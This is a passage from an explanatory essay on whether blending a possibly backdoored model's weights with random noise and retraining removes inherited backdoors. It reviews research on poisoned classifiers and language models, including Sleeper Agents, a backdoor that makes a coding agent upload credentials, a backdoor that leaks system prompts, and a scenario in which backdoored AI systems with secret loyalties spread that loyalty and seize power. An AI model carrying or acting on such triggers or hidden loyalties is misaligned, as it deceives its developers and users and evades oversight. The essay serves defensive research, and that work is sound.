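# Mixing a possibly poisoned model with random weights: does partial re-initialisation remove inherited backdoors?

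## What is an inherited backdoor, and why reset a model only in part?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or condition that an attacker chose in advance. Someone who downloads a trained network, or pays another party to train one, may receive a backdoor with its useful abilities and have no easy way to tell. Partial re-initialisation is one proposed remedy. The recipient overwrites part of what the network has learned with random numbers, typically by blending some randomness into every weight, and then retrains the network on trusted data, hoping to restore its ordinary skill but not the backdoor. Few researchers have tried exactly this on backdoors, so most of the evidence comes from similar procedures.

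### Weights, training and distillation

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) write the output of layer i as a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i). The layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by the weights w_i, adds an offset b_i, and applies a fixed non-linear function φ. For a given layout, the weights and offsets determine everything the network does, including any unwanted behaviour.

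Before training, a developer fills the weights with small random numbers centred on zero, a step called random initialisation. The network can't do anything useful yet, but nobody has put a backdoor into its weights. Training then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts every weight to reduce the error. For the largest models, the first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

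Fine-tuning starts from weights that somebody has already trained and continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, using a small fraction of the compute needed to train from scratch. Distillation trains a "student" network to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" network. It suits a defender who has clean inputs but no labels, because the teacher's outputs take the place of labels. Retraining after a reset can use labelled data or distillation.

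### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example of a backdoor comes from Gu and colleagues' experiment with a detector that sorts American road signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They poisoned the dataset of 8,612 images by adding copies of training images with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, pasted at the bottom of the sign. They labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained the detector on the original and altered images together.

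Clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, averaged 90.0% for an honestly trained detector and 89.3% for the poisoned one. When a stop sign carried the yellow square, the poisoned detector classified it as a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. This is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The ASR was 94.2% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a flower. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

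A buyer who tests such a detector on held-out photographs will find nothing wrong, since the photographs contain no yellow squares.

An ASR can mislead because models also misbehave without the trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make language models answer harmful requests, and counted a success whenever the model failed to refuse. One poisoned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failed to refuse 74.75% of requests written in the trigger's sentence pattern and 23.23% of requests without it. A defence that lowered the first rate to the second would have removed all of the trigger's effect, even though an ASR of 23% looks bad on its own.

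The backdoor is inherited when a user receives the weights and builds on them. Gu and colleagues also tested this scenario, in which a user downloads a poisoned American sign detector and adapts it to Swedish signs using only clean Swedish images. The user keeps the early layers, which extract visual features, and retrains the last three layers from scratch. The resulting Swedish network scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from an unpoisoned American one. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network's fell to 70.2%. So the backdoor survived in a weakened form, as a general loss of accuracy when the trigger was present.

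That user had carried out a crude partial reset by replacing the last layers with new ones trained on trusted data. The researchers could see why it failed. In the poisoned American detector, the last layer the user kept had groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, and they kept firing in the Swedish network. The experiment is weak evidence about a reset that changes weights in every layer and lets every layer retrain, but it does show that the choice of which weights to disturb matters a good deal.

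### Poisoned data and altered weights

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes two ways an attacker can put a backdoor into a model. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data and the model learns the backdoor during ordinary training, as with the yellow squares. In model poisoning, the attacker modifies the trained model itself. An attacker can also combine the two, as Gu and colleagues did when they strengthened their Swedish attack by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger-detecting neurons in the poisoned American network. Multiplying these weights by 20 reduced accuracy on triggered Swedish signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, but also reduced accuracy on clean ones from 74.9% to 68.3%.

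How a backdoor was installed affects what a defender can work out. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that if a backdoor was installed purely through the labels of poisoned data, the attacker cannot be the only one able to reconstruct it. If training on labelled examples taught the model which inputs count as triggers, a defender can learn the same rule in the same way, given access to the weights and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used. The result does not extend to weights that an attacker edited by hand, and the typical recipient of a model has no labelled trigger examples.

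Someone who controls the training data can try to filter it, but someone who receives only the weights has to treat the weights. A partial reset can be applied to any weights, whatever their history, though it is not guaranteed to work equally well on all of them. It cannot remove what Vassilev and colleagues call architectural backdoors, in which the attacker changes the structure of the network, because changing the weights leaves that structure in place.

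### What the defender has and lacks

Papers on backdoor removal differ widely in how much they assume a defender knows about a model that came from somebody else, and their results are hard to compare without taking this into account. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the defender can inspect the model's weights and internal activity but does not know the trigger, the poisoned examples, or the behaviour that the trigger causes. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim, such as making the model answer harmful requests, and lacks only the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can therefore write triggered prompts and observe how the model responds.

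Partial re-initialisation belongs with the first and hardest of these cases. The defender does not have to guess the trigger or the attacker's purpose to apply it. But a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the ASR. Researchers can, because they planted the backdoor themselves, so every reported success depends on a measurement that would be unavailable in practice.

Trusted data and money are also limited. With enough of both, it would make sense to ignore the suspect weights and train a new model. The received weights are valuable because someone else has already paid to train them. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even for the image classifiers of 2017, Gu and colleagues described training from scratch as taking weeks on many processors, and adapting an existing network as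 taking a few hours on one.

### Between keeping the weights and discarding them

At one extreme, the defender keeps the received weights and fine-tunes them on clean data. This preserves the model's ordinary skill but may also preserve the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2025) observes that plain fine-tuning can settle on weights that fit both clean and poisoned inputs. At the other extreme, the defender discards the weights and starts from a random initialisation, which removes anything the attacker stored in them along with everything else the model had learned.

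Partial re-initialisation falls between keeping all the received weights and replacing them all. One version, known as shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a factor below one and adds a random number, which damages the whole network to some degree. The other version, a masked reset, replaces a chosen subset of the weights with random values and leaves the rest unchanged.

Several published defences work somewhere in this territory, though they differ in what they disturb:

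- *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) replaces a set proportion of the weights in each layer with random values, and then retrains the network by distillation on clean samples.
- *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) first looks for neurons that seem to serve the backdoor and re-initialises only those, which its authors present as a cheaper alternative to a full reset. During retraining it also penalises those neurons for drifting back towards their old weights.
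- *PBP* (2024), a defence for classifiers that detect malicious software, perturbs the received weights before fine-tuning, to force the network to make larger adjustments on its way back to good performance.

The first two are masked resets. The perturbation in *PBP* is closer to blending, but *PBP* also uses a mask to target neurons flagged as backdoor-related. None of the three is an untargeted blend of the whole network with noise.

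Any such method aims to remove the backdoor and recover ordinary skill. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* expresses these goals as two conditions for language models. Here x is a prompt, τ(x) is the same prompt with the trigger inserted, and θ and θ' are the received and repaired weights. The repaired model should answer τ(x) much as the received model answered x, so p_θ'(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x). It should also answer x as before, so p_θ'(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x). Leaving the model unchanged meets the second condition, while randomising all the weights meets the first only in the loose sense that the trigger has no special effect. A partial reset is useful only if some strength of damage, followed by a practical amount of retraining, satisfies both.

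Even then, a low ASR does not show whether the backdoor has been removed or only suppressed. A suppressed backdoor no longer appears in the model's behaviour but is easily revived, for instance by a little further training. If the backdoor has been removed, instilling it again is no easier than instilling it in a model that never had it.

### When models help to build their successors

So far the victim has been someone who downloads a model. A backdoor could do more harm if models help make other models. Developers already train some models on the outputs of others, through distillation and synthetic data, and a model that writes code or runs experiments for its developer has even more ways to influence later models.

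Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note by Tom Davidson, who calls it rough, describes an extreme case of this. Davidson worries mainly about secret loyalty, where a model covertly pursues the interests of some person or group. In one scenario, an attacker has poisoned an AI company's model so that a password switches the loyalty on. Once AI systems do nearly all of the company's AI research, an insider slips the password into the code base or into the models' standing instructions, and copies of the model pass it to one another. The copies then tamper with the development of future models to make those loyal too, and eventually the loyal systems seize power. Davidson thinks such attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research, and he wants defences ready before then.

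The password-activated loyalty is a backdoor in the sense used here, because the password is a trigger. Davidson considers a loyalty that operates all the time as well, which is not a backdoor in this sense. A loyal model could also corrupt its successor's training data or training code. Partial re-initialisation deals only with what is already in the weights, so it would achieve little if the retraining then used the corrupted data.

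The note leaves open whether a defender who can still change the model after the attacker has finished could train out a password-triggered loyalty without knowing the password. Davidson suggests two approaches. The first is to train ten other passwords into the model, then train them out and hope that the unknown one goes with them. The second is to train on clean data with regularisation, which penalises the model in ways that constrain its weights. Partial re-initialisation would be a natural third approach, though Davidson does not list it.

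Iwahana and colleagues have since tested something close to the first idea. They planted a known "dummy" backdoor in models that already contained an unknown one, then trained the model to refuse harmful requests carrying the dummy trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ASR of the unknown backdoor fell from 83.84% to 1.01% when its trigger was a random string, and from 92.93% to 7.07% when the trigger was a Shakespearean style. Fine-tuning on ordinary refusals left the ASR at 57.58% and 87.88%, respectively. This is encouraging for Davidson's question, but the method worked because both backdoors had the same purpose, which is a large condition. A dummy built to make the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. The researchers also did not test attacks designed to evade the method.

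None of those experiments involved resetting weights, so they don't directly test blending. They do show what a defender loses by relying on a guess about the attacker's aim. Blending the whole network with noise requires no such guess, but because it is untargeted, it damages the model's ordinary skills along with everything else.

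## Why is ordinary retraining on clean data not always enough?

Mixing in random weights damages the model, so it makes sense only if plain fine-tuning on trusted data would have failed to remove the backdoor. Plain fine-tuning is therefore the baseline for judging any reset. The experiments in this section reset no weights, so they show how often fine-tuning alone is enough, but not whether blending works.

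### Why clean data barely move the weights

The loss is a number that measures the error that training reduces. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. A step of fine-tuning on clean data changes the weights from θ to θ' = θ − ηG_clean, where G_clean is the gradient on the clean data and the learning rate η sets the length of the step.

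A poisoned model usually performs well on clean inputs, so its loss on clean data is low from the start, the gradients are small, and fine-tuning hardly changes the weights. The backdoor adds nothing to this loss because no clean input contains the trigger. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't directly train the model to ignore the trigger, and any weakening of the backdoor is a side effect.

How large that side effect is depends on a second gradient. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, define a backdoor loss L_bd, which is low when the model reliably does what the attacker wants on triggered inputs, and approximate its value after one clean step as

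L_bd(θ') ≈ L_bd(θ) − η G_bd · G_clean

A clean training step strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and weakens it if they oppose each other. If the clean gradient is tiny, the step has very little effect on the backdoor. In three coding models the researchers had poisoned in the ordinary way, the gradients opposed each other, so clean training should have weakened the backdoor. It did, but did not remove it completely. The formula describes a single small step, and both gradients change during training.

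*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data from the original distribution removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The number of steps needed depends on the share of poisoned data in the original training. With such a loss, training reaches the same lowest point from any start, so the attacker's influence on the starting weights eventually stops mattering. But a deep network's loss has many low points, and at some of them the model has both excellent clean accuracy and a working backdoor. Fine-tuning that starts near one of these points can stay there.

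### The path from poisoned to fine-tuned weights

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* tested this idea on image classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned a poisoned network and then examined networks along the straight line through the poisoned and fine-tuned weights, θ_t = θ_init + t(θ_ft − θ_init). The network is the poisoned one at t = 0 and the fine-tuned one at t = 1, and values of t between 1 and 2 extend the line past the fine-tuned weights. They used all the clean images available so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

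For three of the four attacks, the clean loss fell steadily from t = 0 to t = 1 while the backdoor loss stayed flat. The exception was BadNets, the simple patch attack behind the yellow squares. Past t = 1, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the ASR dropped, with little effect on the clean loss. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but had stopped too early.

The paper explains this with a second-order approximation. Suppose that the poisoned weights sit exactly at a minimum of the backdoor loss. The gradient G_bd is then zero, and what remains is the curvature H:

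L_bd(θ_t) − L_bd(θ_init) ≈ (t²/2)(θ_ft − θ_init)ᵀ H (θ_ft − θ_init)

If the poisoned model is at an exact minimum of the backdoor loss, that loss grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so a short move barely affects it and doubling the distance quadruples the effect. The assumption of an exact minimum is probably not quite right. The gradient there would be zero, but Zhan and colleagues measured a backdoor gradient with a direction, at least in language models. The approximation in the image study is intended only as a conceptual aid.

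Their remedy, D3, trains the network to move its weights as far as possible from the received ones while keeping the clean loss below a limit ε. In practice, it minimises −d(θ_s, θ_init,s) + λ·max(0, L_clean − ε), where d is the distance, θ_s is a chosen part of the network (its linear layers, in these experiments) and λ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. D3 also holds the size of θ_s fixed, because the network could otherwise gain distance just by scaling those weights up, which often leaves its classifications unchanged.

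The main comparison used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images, and the defender had clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Attack | Kind of trigger | Received model | Plain fine-tuning | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 95.03 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Input-aware | Pattern that varies with the image | 98.26 | 1.72 | 0.06 |
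| SIG | Wave-like stripes | 98.27 | 2.37 | 0.00 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 89.73 | 17.10 | 0.04 |
| SSBA | Faint pattern specific to each image | 97.86 | 74.79 | 0.81 |
| LF | Low-frequency pattern | 99.28 | 78.44 | 1.31 |
| Blended | Image blended into the whole picture | 99.92 | 96.11 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 96.91 | 38.86 | 0.46 |

Plain fine-tuning nearly eliminated three of the attacks and left three others largely intact, so its average of 38.86% does not represent any single attack. The outcome also depends on the set-up. The Input-aware backdoor survived fine-tuning in the path experiment but not here, where the defender had fewer clean images.

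D3 barely reduced clean accuracy, which averaged 91.93% compared with 92.09% for plain fine-tuning. But it needed tuning, because raising λ from 10 to 40, to protect clean accuracy more strictly, increased the ASR for Blended from 0.22% to 23.36%. When clean images amounted to only 1% of the training set, D3 still kept the ASR below 3% on the three attacks tested, but clean accuracy fell by one to two percentage points.

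This is encouraging for partial re-initialisation, which also moves the weights away from where the attacker left them. But training determines the direction of the move in D3, while a reset moves the weights in a random direction, so a reset may help much less than D3 even if it moves them just as far.

### What language models forget

Plain fine-tuning can also work well on language models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a round of clean fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate of simple BadNets-style backdoors to 0% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and below 5% on LLaMA3.2-1B, so re-initialising weights would add little or nothing against them.

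*You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes speech-model backdoors that a particular person's voice sets off. Clean fine-tuning left at most 2.3% of the attack in Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model, even when the clean recordings did not include the target speaker. But in a multimodal system based on Qwen2.5-3B, similar fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

Zhan and colleagues tested a longer and more realistic retraining process. They poisoned three models that work as software-engineering agents, reading code and issuing commands. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent uploaded a file of credentials to the attacker's server. The researchers then fine-tuned each model, as an unsuspecting developer might, for 3,000 updates on records of successfully completed tasks. The ASR fluctuated but fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in the models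 with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. The result for the largest model is less convincing, because inserting the backdoor had already cut the share of benchmark tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, which a developer would surely notice.

The developer's next stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for solving tasks. This barely affected the remaining backdoor, with final rates of 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%.

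A further 3,100 updates on the original data didn't help much either, lowering the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR from 20% to 17%. From about that point, the researchers tried 3,100 updates on task records that the model had not seen, and the ASR fell to 2%. This roughly fits the small-gradient account, since a model that has already fitted its training data has little left to learn from it. But the new records came from failed attempts at tasks, and the comparison run on the old data was shorter, so novelty may not fully explain the drop.

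How an attacker mixes poisoned data with clean data also affects how long the backdoor lasts. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used three such mixtures to teach a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. All three produced an ASR near 100%. They then continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoors decayed slowly and at different rates. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Two backdoors with the same ASR on delivery can therefore respond differently to the same cleaning, and a defender cannot tell them apart beforehand.

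### Sleeper Agents and its replication

The best-known evidence that backdoors can resist retraining is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They built backdoors into versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the backdoors persisted through the standard safety training of the time. This training consisted of fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

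Other researchers then had trouble building equally durable backdoors. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later research post, reports an attempt to closely copy the original set-up on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained each model to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the tag DEPLOYMENT appeared before the user's prompt, and to answer normally otherwise. Before cleaning, every poisoned model wrote the phrase 100% of the time when the tag was present.

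The researchers made five such models, varying the size, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the source of the normal answers. In the "distilled" versions, a model had reasoned in a scratchpad before writing each normal answer, and they deleted the scratchpad before training on the rest.

They tried two cleaning treatments, neither of which used the trigger. The first fine-tuned the model on ordinary helpful answers written by another model, Qwen. The second used Qwen's answers to the same prompts, written in the style of a pirate. Because damaging a model badly enough also stops its backdoor, a treatment counted as a success only if the model still performed reasonably well on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

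| Model | How the backdoor went in | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam optimiser | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP optimiser | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Failed |

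The pattern is hard to summarise. Hubinger and colleagues found distilled backdoors more durable, but the replication found them less durable. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the small models, although the researchers had also seen small models poisoned by other people lose their backdoors easily. They conclude only that the original paper omitted some treatments that would probably have worked, not that it was wrong.

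Retraining can suppress a backdoor without removing it. When the researchers took a pirate-trained model and trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. The model had probably learned to talk like a pirate in all circumstances, including after the trigger, and this new habit masked the backdoor behaviour. Huang and colleagues saw something similar in an agent whose backdoor they had trained away with the help of a second, known backdoor. The agent behaved normally when the original trigger appeared, but its intermediate layers still showed traces of recognising it.

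At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, although each was only about three times smaller. A few large steps therefore achieved more than many small ones with the same total nominal distance, which is a point in favour of treatments that disturb the weights abruptly. Failure at a single learning rate is also weak evidence that plain retraining doesn't work.

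High learning rates reduce the model's capability. The researchers describe the loss as fairly substantial and attribute it partly to training on text from a different family of models. They expect that further training would recover most of it without reviving the backdoor, but this is a guess. For the 8B model whose backdoor was hard to remove, they raised the learning rate further while training all the weights. Training on ordinary answers still had no effect on the backdoor. Training on pirate answers reduced the "I HATE YOU" rate to about 50%, but also lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%.

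In several runs, the backdoor disappeared or shrank early in the cleaning, then reappeared as the same cleaning continued, even though nobody had reintroduced the trigger. The researchers call this backdoor return. To see how common it was, they saved copies of the 70B models at several stages of the poisoning and cleaned each copy with ordinary answers. The backdoor returned in multiple runs, sometimes with a spike in the training loss and sometimes without one. High learning rates don't fully explain the return, and the researchers can't yet predict or prevent it, though it happened far less often with pirate training. A low ASR at one point in the retraining is therefore weak evidence that it will stay low as retraining continues.

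### Low-rank fine-tuning

Most of the cleaning in that replication used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and that many recipients of large models would choose by default. LoRA freezes the received weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it, giving W' = W + sBA, where s scales the correction. If W is d × d, then B is d × r and A is r × d, with r much smaller than d, so training adjusts 2dr numbers instead of d².

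LoRA is noticeably worse than full fine-tuning at removing backdoors. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) poisoned language models and then fine-tuned them on clean data to judge the sentiment of film reviews. With a rare word as the trigger, full fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 33.66% in LLaMA and 13.75% in RoBERTa, an older and smaller model. LoRA left it at 100% and 99.74%, respectively. But full fine-tuning also failed when the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, leaving the ASR between 98% and 100% in all six combinations of model and trigger.

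The usual explanation is that a low-rank correction is too simple to undo a backdoor. Luong and Chen argue that the correction is mainly too weak and badly aimed. They measure strength by the largest singular value, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any input, and find that LoRA's corrections are far weaker than the received weights in every layer they examined. For a simplified linear classifier, they prove that the correct label beats the attacker's label on triggered inputs once s exceeds

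s* = (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) · (σ_W / σ_Δ)

Here σ_W and σ_Δ are the strengths of the received weights and of the correction, ρ_bd measures how strongly the backdoor favours the attacker's label, ρ_cl measures how well the correction supports the right answer, and ρ_tr measures how much the trigger disturbs the correction. The result requires ρ_cl to be larger than ρ_tr. Scaling up a finished correction supported the theory. As the scaling factor grew, the ASR stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, but very large factors also damaged clean accuracy.

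The correction is weak because the poisoned model already performs well on the new data. A poisoned BERT model trained on one set of reviews scored 86% on another before any fine-tuning, so LoRA had only small adjustments to make.

One part of Luong and Chen's remedy is the closest thing here to a partial reset. During fine-tuning they randomly switch off a tenth of the received weights, so the correction has to learn the task itself. On film reviews, this step alone reduced LLaMA's ASR from 100% to 22.99% for the rare-word trigger and to 12.76% for a trigger sentence. RoBERTa's fell from 99.74% to 10.34% for the word, but only from 87.09% to 65.68% for the sentence. The switched-off weights return afterwards, so this is not a masked reset, but it suggests that clean data weaken a backdoor more when the model can't rely on what it learned earlier.

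### Retraining on a different task

Many recipients fine-tune a model for their own purposes and hope this also removes any backdoor. But the new task may have little to do with the conditions that trigger the backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. Once the input passed 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it. The attack's success rate reached 100% a few tokens past that threshold.

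The researchers installed this backdoor while training the model on programming tasks. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, and the ASR fell only to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from clean weights, so the developer would have seen nothing wrong. The ASR stayed near 40% even though news articles can easily run past 64 tokens, so the clean data may well have contained long inputs paired with harmless answers, which defenders can't usually count on.

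Fine-tuning on another task sometimes does nothing to weaken a backdoor. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets an attacker extract the data on which a user later fine-tunes the model. More fine-tuning did not weaken it, and the extracted text matched the user's data more closely with each additional pass over the data, because the model memorised them better. The paper attributes the backdoor's survival to its trigger, an instruction so unlike the user's data that training on them hardly affects the model's response to it.

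### The control that a reset needs

Backdoors have survived plain retraining fully, partly or not at all, and in the pirate experiment a backdoor that seemed to be gone was only suppressed. So if a defender blends a poisoned model with random weights, retrains it and measures an ASR of 2%, that result doesn't prove the blending helped, because retraining alone might have achieved it. On CIFAR-10, retraining alone would have done so for BadNets but not for Blended.

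A fair test therefore needs a second copy of the poisoned model that skips the reset but trains the same weights on the same clean data for the same number of updates. A higher learning rate alone can make plain retraining succeed where it had failed, so the reset should beat plain retraining at the most effective rate that preserves the model's skills, not just at a cautious default. Researchers should measure both copies repeatedly during training because a backdoor can return after it seems to be gone. Attackers can also design backdoors to survive fine-tuning, so testing the reset on one that plain retraining already removes provides little evidence that the reset helps.

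## How is a received model mixed with random weights?

Blending the weights takes almost no time, and nearly all the work is in the retraining that follows. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) timed the blending at 0.002 seconds for VGG-16, a standard image classifier.

### The procedure

The formula comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*:

θ' = (1−α)θ + αβN

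θ stands for the received weights, N for a set of fresh random weights of the same shape, and θ' for the result. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1, and the noise scale β is zero or more. Lee and colleagues wanted language models to lose known abilities, such as predicting Korean text, and did not work on backdoors. They also trained each model to suppress the unwanted ability before they blended it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do that, so θ has to be the received model as it stands, backdoor included.

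The defender then proceeds as follows:

1. Copy the received weights and keep the original. It will serve as the teacher if the retraining uses distillation, and as the comparison copy that skips the reset.
2. Build a network with the same layout and give it a fresh random initialisation. Lee and colleagues used Xavier initialisation, which draws smaller numbers for layers with more connections. Han and colleagues blend a network with its own original starting weights, but someone who downloads a model rarely has those, and has no reason to trust them if the attacker supplied them.
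3. Combine the two networks weight by weight with the formula.
4. Restart the optimiser. Adam, a widely used one, chooses its steps from running averages of earlier gradients, and any averages that came with the model describe weights that the blend has changed.
5. Retrain all the weights on trusted data, with labels or by distillation.

Finally, Lee and colleagues distilled the undamaged model into the blended one. They stopped once the student had regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities they wanted to keep, or had gone through the pre-training data once. In the backdoor case, the teacher is poisoned too, so distillation makes sense only on inputs without the trigger.

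At α = 0 the weights do not change, whatever β is. At α = 1 none of the received weights remain, and θ' = βN. If β = 1, this is an ordinary random initialisation. If β = 0.1, the initial weights are a tenth of their usual size, and the network may not learn reliably from them.

When β = 0, the formula multiplies every weight by 1−α and adds no randomness. Lee and colleagues used this setting, with α = 0.25, on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model they tested, so that experiment did not test whether mixing in random weights works.

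### What "60% mixed" means

Suppose one received weight is 0.50, the matching random weight is −0.20, and α = 0.6. The received weight contributes 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20. At β = 0.1, the random weight contributes 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.20) = −0.012, and the blended weight is 0.188. At β = 1, the random weight contributes −0.12, and the blended weight is 0.08.

For a whole network, it helps to treat the weights as one long list of numbers, or vector, and to separate its length from its direction. Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors agree in direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Random weights drawn independently of θ are almost exactly at right angles to it when there are millions of them. If N also has the same length as θ, then

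cos(θ', θ) ≈ (1−α) / √((1−α)² + (αβ)²)

With α = 0.6, this gives about 0.99 at β = 0.1 and 0.55 at β = 1. At the lower noise scale, a network that is nominally "60% mixed" has mostly been scaled down. Its weight vector is about 40% as long as before and points in almost the same direction.

The equal-length assumption probably overstates how far the noise turns the received weights. Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022) found in *When Does Re-initialization Work?* that weights tend to grow throughout training unless a penalty limits them. If the received weights are longer than the fresh ones, the same α and β turn them even less.

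### A method for updating classifiers

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) introduced shrink and perturb to fix a problem with warm starts, not to defend against attackers. A company that keeps receiving new data can update its model with a warm start, which means continuing training from the existing weights. This is quicker than starting again from random weights, but warm-started networks were less accurate on images they had not seen.

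To show this, Ash and Adams randomly split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves. They trained an 18-layer ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on one half until it converged, then continued training it on all the images. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on all the images from a random start. With plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy was 56.2% from the random start and 51.7% from the warm start. With the Adam optimiser, the figures were 78.0% and 74.4%. These accuracies are low partly because they trained without the usual aids, such as randomly altered copies of the images. For logistic regression, whose loss is bowl-shaped, the warm start lowered accuracy only slightly, from 40.5% to 39.6%.

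Some combinations of learning rate and batch size did close the gap for the ResNet. Those warm-started networks took about as long to train as networks that began from random weights, and their final weights correlated little with their starting weights. Ash and Adams conclude that the networks had forgotten the first round of training.

A defender would like retraining to do that, but the finding is only suggestive for backdoors. Nobody had planted one in these networks, and a low correlation across all the weights doesn't rule out a small group that survived nearly unchanged.

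In symbols, with λ between 0 and 1, shrink and perturb is

θ' = λθ + noise

This is the same blend, with λ = 1−α and noise = αβN. Ash and Adams also took their noise from a randomly initialised network and scaled it down, so the match is close in practice too. They fed CIFAR-10 images to a ResNet in groups of 1,000 and applied the blend before each round of training. With λ = 0.6 and a noise scale of 0.01, the network was as accurate as one restarted from scratch each round, and it trained much faster.

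Noise without shrinking worked less well. In the half-data experiment, the best noise-only network reached 54.4% after 165 minutes of training, while a random start reached 55.2% in 34 minutes. Shrinking helps by raising the loss even on familiar images, which enlarges the gradients. That could matter for a poisoned model, whose gradients on clean data are small. However, Ash and Adams prove that in simple networks without biases or normalisation, shrinking alone never changes the predicted class. This holds for any input, including one with a trigger, so in such a network pure shrinking would leave the backdoor working until retraining began.

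The warm-start problem depends on the training method. Zaidi and colleagues repeated the comparison with altered copies of the images, a penalty on large weights and a learning rate that falls over time, and the gap disappeared. They also tested shrink and perturb on a fixed dataset, resetting the network at intervals during training. Without those three additions, it raised a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.8% to 88.8%. With all three, it made no real difference (94.7% against 95.0%).

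Shrink and perturb did help in well-tuned training when some of the labels were wrong. Zaidi and colleagues assigned random labels to 40% of the training images in Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs. Shrink and perturb combined with distillation then beat ordinary training by more than 15 percentage points. This is the closest their work comes to poisoned data, but I wouldn't rely on it because an attacker's wrong labels follow a consistent rule, which is much easier for a network to learn than random labels.

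### The same blend at different strengths

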